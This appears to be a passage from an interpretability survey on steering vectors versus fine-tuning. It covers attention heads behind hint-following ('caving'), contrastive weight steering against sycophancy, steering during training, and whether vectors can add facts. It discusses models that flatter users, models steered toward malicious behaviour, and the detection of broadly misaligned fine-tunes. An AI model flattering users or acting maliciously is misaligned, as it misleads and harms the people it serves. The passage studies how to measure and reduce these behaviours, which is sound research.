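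In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found similar reuse in attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each look up information separately. They studied "caving", in which a model switches to a wrong option because the prompt hints at it, for instance with "I think the answer is B." In Llama-3.1-8B and two other models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint undid 69 to 92% of these switches. The heads were already there before chat training. LoRA training on about 200 general examples of a helpful assistant, none containing a hint, made the base model cave in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

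Gupta and colleagues then tried to get the same effect from a single vector. At layer 12 they subtracted the base model's average activation from that of the model trained on 939,000 examples, and added the difference to the base model at the token where the answer begins. The table gives results on 120 questions, as shares of all answers. (45 of them share their question with an item used to compute the vector, so the figures may flatter it a little.)

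| Llama-3.1-8B (for comparison) | Picks the hinted wrong option | Correct when there is no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Base model plus one vector | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The vector fully reproduces the tendency to follow hints, but the model with the vector is only half as accurate as the fine-tuned model. Researchers who measured only hint-following would have concluded that one direction accounted for the whole effect of fine-tuning. Any study runs the same risk if it compares a vector with fine-tuning only on the behaviour used to extract the vector.

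In a later training stage, reinforcement learning made two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters more sensitive to hints. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions of each model from before and after that stage. For hints of the "I think the answer is B" kind, the swap moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity, so most of the change was in those layers' attention patterns. A constant vector can also shift attention, but only by favouring certain earlier tokens regardless of the current one.

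### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

Subtraction also works on the weights themselves. In contrastive weight steering, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on small, opposed sets of answers, such as sycophantic ones (which flatter the user or agree regardless of the facts) and their opposite. To get the answers, they have the model respond to simple questions under an instruction that asks for the trait or for its opposite, then remove the instruction before training. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies and θ₀ those of the original, the steered model has the weights

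θ = θ₀ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

where k is the steering strength. Suppose training on sycophantic answers changes two particular weights by 0.5 and 0.2, and training on the opposite answers changes them by −0.3 and 0.2. The difference is 0.8 and 0. The second change is common to both copies, perhaps because both sets of answers have the same length and style, so it cancels. Difference in means removes shared properties of texts in the same way.

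What the edit adds to a layer's output still depends on the input. For one matrix it adds

k(ΔW₊ − ΔW₋)h

and if both copies come from LoRA of rank r, the difference can have a rank of up to 2r. It can therefore write along several directions at once, by different amounts on different tokens, in every layer that the training touched.

Weight steering's developers compared it with activation steering by persona vectors. A persona vector for a character trait is the difference in mean activations between answers written under the same kind of opposed instructions. On sycophancy questions that differed a lot from the training examples, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing an answer's content as well as its tone.

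They also fine-tuned a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggests the right answer, then tested it on problems in which the user's answer was always wrong. Weight steering was again better at undoing the model's habit of agreeing with the user.

Similar differences appeared for other traits. When the researchers steered toward malicious behaviour, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. It also led the model to contradict its own reasoning more often when it reasoned before answering. In another test, the researchers tried to make a model trained on arithmetic refuse harmful requests phrased as arithmetic problems, using only blatantly harmful examples. Weight steering worked, but activation steering on the same examples did not. Mixing the refusals into the training data also generalised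 surprisingly far.

These results favour weight steering, but it differs from persona vectors in two ways. A weight edit can change the model in more ways than a vector can, and it is fitted by gradient descent, whereas a persona vector is computed from averages. Wu and colleagues showed with preference-trained vectors that replacing difference in means with gradient training can greatly improve a vector without changing its form. Comparing weight steering with a vector trained on the same two sets of answers would show how much of the advantage comes from editing weights. The tests for side effects also relied on multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to longer answers.

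Weight steering is effectively fine-tuning with a strength that can be adjusted afterwards without further training. It needs two short training runs, and the edited model runs at the original speed. The researchers used LoRA for both runs because it worked better than full fine-tuning for the related task of detecting unwanted traits. To detect them, they measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes from a new training run and a weight vector for malicious behaviour. With a few exceptions, this identified the runs that had made a model broadly misaligned, without needing a prompt on which it misbehaved. An informal attempt to repeat weight steering on a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced coherent text and a steadily increasing effect over a wide range of strengths.

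### Steering while the model trains

Steering during fine-tuning can also change what the model learns. Suppose 73% of the training answers are cheerful, but only 12% of the original model's answers are. To match the data, training must raise the log-odds of a cheerful answer by about 3, from −2 to 1. If a steering vector provides that increase during training, the model matches the data on cheerfulness from the start. The gradient for that trait is then close to zero, and the weights learn only the other traits of the answers. When the vector is removed after training, the share of cheerful answers should return to about 12%.

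This is the idea behind a method introduced with persona vectors in 2025. To prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait, one steers it toward that trait during training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain it by writing the ideal result of training on preferences as

log p*(y) = log p₀(y) + (1/β)(log c₁(y) + log c₂(y) + …) + constant

where p₀ is the model before training, β sets how far it may move, and each c scores how strongly the answer y shows one concept that the preferences reward. Some of these concepts are intended, such as helpfulness, and others only happen to accompany the preferred answers. Steering toward an accidental concept puts its term into the starting model, so the training no longer has to learn it. Steering away from a wanted concept has the opposite effect and makes the training teach more of it.

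Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which is too large to be a small model. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a standard training set to show a trait such as formality, overconfidence or cheerfulness, and did the same for the preference data. Ordinary training taught the model each trait. Steering during the preference stage and changing the reward directly both reduced the traits substantially. Removing individual tokens from the data worked less reliably for traits spread over a whole answer.

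Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, removes the concept instead of supplying it. It projects the concept's direction u out of the residual stream throughout training, so the loss doesn't depend on the stream's component along u. The gradient at the point of projection therefore has no component along u, and training doesn't push earlier layers to write more of the concept there.

When steering supplies a trait during training, the model can fit the data without learning the trait. When ablation blocks one direction, learning the trait still helps the model fit the data, so training can produce it in another way. This may be why Minder and colleagues found that concept ablation did little to weaken the traces of narrow fine-tuning, whereas adding ordinary text to the training data, which removes the benefit of learning the trait, worked well.

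Neither method replaces fine-tuning or reduces the compute it takes. Their advantage is that the finished model needs no intervention when it runs. A prompt may achieve the same thing more simply, without anyone having to find a direction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out after training. This way, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general.

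### New knowledge and skills

Most of the training that a vector could imitate taught a disposition, such as liking cats, following hints or staying on one topic. The original model already had what these required, including information about cats and the ability to read a hint. The vectors that matched reinforcement learning on mathematics also fit this pattern. In interpreting their results, Sinii and colleagues assume that a vector can only amplify what the network already contains. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, which they attribute to its finer control.

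New facts make a different demand. Suppose a layer represents n subjects by independent vectors h₁, …, hₙ and has to add a different answer vector for each, so that

ΔW hᵢ = aᵢ for every i

If the answers are independent too, ΔW must have a rank of at least n. A rank-1 edit can change the output along only one direction, and a constant vector shifts the activations equally for every subject. Later layers can make some use of that shift, which is presumably how one vector can sometimes add a single association, but they can't turn it into hundreds of unrelated facts that they don't already store.

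Evidence from inside trained models supports this. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that full fine-tuning produces high-rank weight changes, which is also what one would expect if full fine-tuning can store many separate associations.

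This could be tested directly on a small model by fully fine-tuning it on several hundred new facts in varied contexts, adding only the average shift δ̄ to the original model, and asking both models about the facts. If narrow training on facts works like narrow training on preferences, the steered original should answer correctly, not just talk about the right subject.
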